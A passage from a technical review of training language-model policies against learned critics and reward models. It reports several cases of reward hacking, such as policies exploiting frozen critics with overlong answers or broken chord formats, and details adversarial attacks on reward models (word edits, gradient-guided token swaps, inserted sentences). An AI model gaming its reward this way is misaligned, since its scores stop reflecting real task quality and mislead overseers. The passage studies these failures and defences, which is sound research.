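Three other systems from 2025 train a critic and a policy together. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to solve maths problems, using a critic that compares each solution with a reference answer. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that adds chords to a melody while a musician plays it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement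 Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses worked examples to train language models to reason. Its method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

The four differ in how they stabilize training and in what the critic learns to reject:

| System | What the critic learns to score low | Critic updates | Other stabilizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | the student's current answers | 1 per policy update | one epoch of warm-up for both networks |
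| Cooper | correct solutions that a language model has rewritten to be wrong | 1 per policy update | a fixed rule picks the correct solutions; KL penalty |
| Music | the policy's current chord sequences | 67 per 1,000 policy updates | updates only while the policy's score is high; softened labels; KL penalty |
| Reasoning | the policy's wrong answers and corrupted expert solutions | 3 per policy update | examples stored from the last 50 batches; clipped rewards; 250 steps of critic warm-up; KL penalty |

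These methods control how fast the critic learns and what it learns from, rather than limiting its slope as spectral normalization and gradient penalties do.

The warm-up matters a great deal in distillation. Chi and colleagues scored the students' answers with another language model, GPT-4o. With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on the main test set, against 49.2 for plain imitation of the teacher's answers. It scored 49.0 without the critic's warm-up and 49.7 without the student's. Chi and colleagues explain that without the student's warm-up, the critic can separate the two sets of answers too easily at the start, a problem early image GANs also had.

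### What happened to the frozen critics

Two of the systems included a comparison with a frozen critic, and in both the policy exploited it.

Chi and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, then froze it while they trained a critic on its answers for two epochs. They then froze the critic and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far from the teacher's style. A student trained alongside a critic that kept updating showed no such change. The full run lasted about 2,400 steps, of which about 1,600 were adversarial.

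This is good evidence that a critic which keeps updating prevents an exploit that a frozen one allows. It is weaker evidence about the moving critic itself, because the frozen critic was a separate network trained only against one early version of the student. Testing whether joint training makes a critic harder to exploit would have required running the frozen-critic test on the final critic from the joint run.

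The way checkpoints were chosen also makes hacking harder to see in the final scores. Chi and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. A student that drifted towards very long answers late in training would not appear in the results. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored above its teacher on all four test sets (52.1 against 51.7 on the main one). A student that only imitates should not do that, so the score must partly reflect something other than closeness to the teacher, or the luck of picking the best of nearly fifty checkpoints. Human raters did prefer the method to plain imitation. In almost all comparisons, they chose its answers more than half the time and the other answers less than 30% of the time.

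Hong and colleagues compared four rewards on two small models. The fixed rule is a program that extracts the final answer and checks it. These are averages over five sets of maths problems, as percentages of correct solutions:

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Fixed rule | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen critic | 29.2 | 24.8 |
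| Critic that trains with the policy | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper gives 38.91 as the average for Qwen2.5 with the frozen critic, but the five scores in that row average 29.17, so the damage was worse than the text suggests. Around step 120, the policy's reward from the frozen critic jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while the policy's accuracy on one problem set dropped from 58% to below 52%. The policy with the moving critic kept a reward around 0.5 and continued to improve.

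The moving critic beat the fixed rule, the simplest reward, by only half a percentage point on each model. The policy didn't exploit the fixed rule either, even though the rule cannot learn, so most of the moving critic's gain over the frozen critic comes from avoiding a severe failure that the rule also avoids.

Hong and colleagues tested the moving critic on VerifyBench, a fixed set of solutions with known correctness. Its accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout training, varying by less than half a point. But the frozen critic had scored 89.42% on the same benchmark, and the policy then exploited it within 120 steps. A similar score therefore doesn't show that another critic is safe to freeze. In their main experiments, they didn't train a new policy against the final critic.

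Cooper never trains its critic on the policy's own wrong solutions, including any that have fooled the critic. For each problem, the fixed rule looks for a correct solution among the policy's attempts, a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the critic learns to score the original above the rewrite. If no attempt passes the rule, the critic gets no update from that problem, so an exploit that replaced all the correct solutions would stop the updates meant to correct it. The experiments give no sign that this happened, and the small critic may generalize from rewritten solutions to real exploits. A critic in an ordinary GAN doesn't need to generalize this way because it trains on the generator's own outputs.

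On VerifyBench, the rule accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct. It missed 204 other correct ones because it couldn't extract their answers, but the solutions it accepts are reliable positive examples. The rule therefore gives the critic a source of truth that neither network can change. In image GANs, the critic's only such source is real photographs.

### Shortcuts that survive joint training

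The simplest way to train a critic on expert demonstrations is to label everything from the expert as good and everything from the policy as bad. The critic can then succeed by recognizing the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a model of 3 billion parameters. They measured how often one sampled solution was correct and how well the critic's reward tracked correctness:

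| What counts as a good example | Correct solutions | Correlation of reward with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions only | 31% | 0.18 |
| Also policy solutions with the expert's final answer | 56% | 0.47 |
| The same, with corrupted expert solutions as bad examples | 56% | 0.54 |

The correlation of the reward with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 between the first and last versions. A critic that responds to the expert's formatting has a blind spot, because a policy can copy the formatting and still get the sums wrong. Changing the labels improved the policy much more than reward clipping, one of the stabilizers, did. When Fanconi and colleagues varied the clipping limit, accuracy stayed between 52% and 58%, and with no clipping it was 58%.

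The labels need only the expert's final answer, so the method can still be used where no program can check correctness. They are rough, since a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Because of the labels, the critic judges more than who wrote the text, and some of the success comes from this extra information rather than the adversarial game.

Joint training of the policy and critic still failed in some runs, even with all the stabilizers. On GSM8K, a model with 7 billion parameters produced 85.8% correct solutions when the critic scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token, and 38.4% when it scored every token. Plain imitation of the expert's text gave 70.1%. Scoring more tokens gives the critic more chances to be wrong, and the policy is trained on those errors.

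Fanconi and colleagues warn that such failures can look like success in the training curves. In a GAN, a fall in the critic's accuracy to 50% usually means that the generator has caught up with the data. In their runs on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many subjects, the reward could rise and the critic's accuracy could fall towards 50% without lasting gains in correctness. The policy had become harder for the critic to distinguish from the expert but no better at the task. Only a separate check against known answers distinguished this from real improvement.

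With the best way of scoring for each combination of model and dataset, the method beat plain imitation in seven of nine cases. Picking the scoring after seeing the results overstates the method's advantage, though, and in several cases the scoring choice mattered more than the choice of method.

Wu and colleagues' music system is open to a different shortcut. Its main reward measures how well the chords fit the melody, and a policy trained on that reward alone ends up using only a few safe chords. A musician who played with ReaLchords, an earlier system trained this way, complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The critic's only input is the chords, and it is trained to distinguish the policy's sequences from those in real songs, so it can penalize repetition. It gives one reward per sequence, Ho and Ermon's $-\log(1-D)$, which is added to the melody reward and some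 rule-based penalties.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real songs | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critic | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critic | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is the estimated number of distinct chord patterns. The critic recovered most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results. The diversity measure isn't fully independent, because it compares sequences using one of the networks that supply the reward. The user study is better evidence. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt.

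The critic alone did not prevent reward hacking. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties and kept everything else, the policy produced sequences that broke the chord format, and the harmony and diversity scores became meaningless. Real songs never contain such sequences, so a good critic should reject them easily. Restoring only the rule against invalid sequences brought back reasonable results, with harmony at 0.488 and diversity at 25.1.

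Either the critic scored the broken sequences as realistic or the melody reward outweighed the critic's, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The second possibility is likely enough to worry about because the critic's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, cannot fall below zero. A terrible sequence can lose the critic's reward but can't be penalized further, so a large enough gain in the melody reward will always make up for the loss. Doubling the weight of the critic's reward didn't help in general either. It lowered harmony to 0.456 and left diversity slightly lower, at 26.3.

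### Hardening a reward model before using it

Most language models that learn from human preferences train against a fixed reward model. The reward model first learns from pairs of answers, in which a person or another model chose one and rejected the other, and then scores the policy's answers. Training the policy is therefore a long frozen-critic test, in which the reward model has to keep scoring accurately without further updates. Wu and colleagues note that policies trained on learned rewards can end up producing unintelligible text that still scores well.

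Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models to resist attack beforehand, much as others had done with image critics. During training they alter each answer $y$ into a version $\tilde y$ and penalize the reward model $R$ if the altered version scores higher:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;R(\tilde y)-R(y)\big)^2$$

The alterations include misspelling or repeating words, replacing tokens selected using the model's gradient, and inserting an unrelated sentence. Another method perturbs the tokens' numerical representations instead of the text. The combined version uses all four methods.

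The researchers then attacked the finished models. They took 100 prompts where every model scored the chosen answer above each of three rejected ones, and edited the rejected answers until one outscored the chosen answer or the attack reached 512 steps. Each step tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16. Failed attacks count as 512 steps in the average. The sentence insertion is a separate test, which succeeds if an irrelevant sentence raises the chosen answer's score at all.

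| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling, deleting or swapping words | 93.3% (98 steps) | 62.7% (276 steps) |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% (94 steps) | 64.7% (272 steps) |
| Plausible word swaps from a language model | 99.3% (49 steps) | 97.0% (83 steps) |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The training made the attacks slower and in some cases much less likely to succeed. It had not included the plausible word swaps, and it made little difference to how often they succeeded. Of the four attacks, this one is the closest to what a language model might write during its own training, because it needs no access to the reward model's weights and makes the most natural-looking edits. Defences also transferred poorly between kinds of attack. For example, training on word edits did little to stop inserted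 sentences. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs was almost unchanged, at 62.9% against 63.3%.

Tamber and colleagues warn that a small search budget would have made all the models look safer than they are, just as too short a search for the worst opponent makes the duality gap look smaller than it is. Their budget is large, but editing one answer for 512 rounds is a different search from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy over thousands of prompts.

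They therefore trained policies against the fixed reward models, with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained with the hardened models drifted less from the original language model, measured by KL divergence per token. Less drift could just mean that the hardened reward taught the policy less, so the comparison needs a separate judge. Tamber and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,774 prompts, and averaged over both orders of presentation:

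| KL coefficient | Prefers the policy from the hardened reward model | Tie | Prefers the policy from the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Stronger adversarial training gave about the same result, although it made the reward model worse at ordinary preference pairs than it was without adversarial training. This is evidence that resistance to attack helps the policy in a way that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure. The judge may share weaknesses with the reward models, since all are language models. The attack results also come from a reward model with 3 billion parameters, while these policies and their reward models have 8 billion.

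Unlike the four systems with moving critics, these experiments include both a direct attack on the finished critic and a policy that optimizes against it while it stays fixed. Tamber and colleagues also describe a related method by Bukharin and colleagues (2025), which trains a policy to write poor answers that score well, then adds those answers to the reward model's training. This makes the hardening more similar to the attack a policy would make.

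### Whether a moving critic has to be robust

A critic that keeps training has a much easier task than a frozen one, because it only needs to be accurate on the answers that the policy gives now or could reach before the critic's next update. Training limits how far the policy can move in that time, since the algorithms cap the size of each policy update and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model. The critic isn't used after training, so it doesn't matter how easily it could be fooled at that point.

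The student in the distillation experiment needed about 300 steps to exploit a frozen critic, and the policy in Cooper needed about 120. These results suggest that a critic trained after every step would have more than a hundred chances to respond before an opponent learned to exploit it, and a small correction each time might be enough. On this view, testing the final critic against a new opponent without further training removes the updates that kept it from being exploited.

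The argument depends on the critic encountering the exploit and adapting to it in time, but neither is guaranteed. Cooper's critic doesn't train on the policy's failures. The music critic is frozen for most of the run, because Wu and colleagues let it train only when the average reward it gives the policy over three updates exceeds 1.0. For a single sequence, that reward corresponds to $D\approx0.63$. In the last 800 of the 1,000 policy updates, the critic trained only 27 times, or about once every 30 updates. The stabilizer slows the critic because a critic that learns too fast gives the policy no useful signal, but this also gives the policy time to exploit the critic.

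There is direct evidence that a critic can fall behind even when it trains at every step. Ma and colleagues tracked how often the critic in a distillation run scored the teacher's answer above a new one from the student. If the student wrote exactly like the teacher, the critic would be right half the time on average. Its accuracy fell below half six times, which means it scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not at those points. The dips were temporary, and random variation between batches may account for some of them, but a student that only matched the teacher would not outscore it on average.

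Ma and colleagues blame part of this on forgetting, which lets the student go back to answers that the critic has stopped rejecting. Their remedy is to fill half of each training batch for the critic with earlier comparisons between teacher and student. The student still learns only from its current answers. If $L_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's loss on the earlier comparisons and $L_{\text{new}}$ its loss on current ones, the combined loss satisfies

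$$\tfrac12 L_{\text{new}}+\tfrac12 L_{\text{old}}\;\ge\;\tfrac12 L_{\text{old}}$$

The critic can't reach a low loss while misjudging the earlier answers.

With the stored answers, the critic's accuracy varied less over the run and fell below half only once. The students' win rates with outside judges were one to two percentage points higher than with training on current answers alone. The critic is now trained against a mixture of past and present students, so its reward is slightly out of date. In an example with two possible answers, the student's recent versions gave the better one more often than the current version does, so the stored answers shrink the gap in reward between the two from 2.77 to 2.01. Ma and colleagues prove that using stored answers is worthwhile when they reduce the random error in the reward by more than they bias it, but this is an assumption about the run that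 the method does not guarantee.

Like the old games in KataGo's training data, the store protects against repeated exploits but not new ones, because it holds only exploits that a recent student has already used.

The argument for a moving critic also applies only while the critic is being updated. Fanconi and colleagues use their critic after training to choose among 16 solutions that a model writes for each question, picking the one with the highest average reward. This improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method, by up to 17.4 percentage points. The critics also helped to select among solutions from a model that had never trained against them, in all 18 combinations they tried.

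Picking the best of 16 is a weak form of optimization against a fixed critic. An exploit that a model writes once in 10,000 solutions will be among the 16 for only 0.16% of questions, whereas a policy trained on the critic's reward would learn to write it every time. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the run whose policy had ended at 38.4% correct. Training against that run's critic had damaged the policy, but the critic could still pick out better solutions among those the policy wrote.
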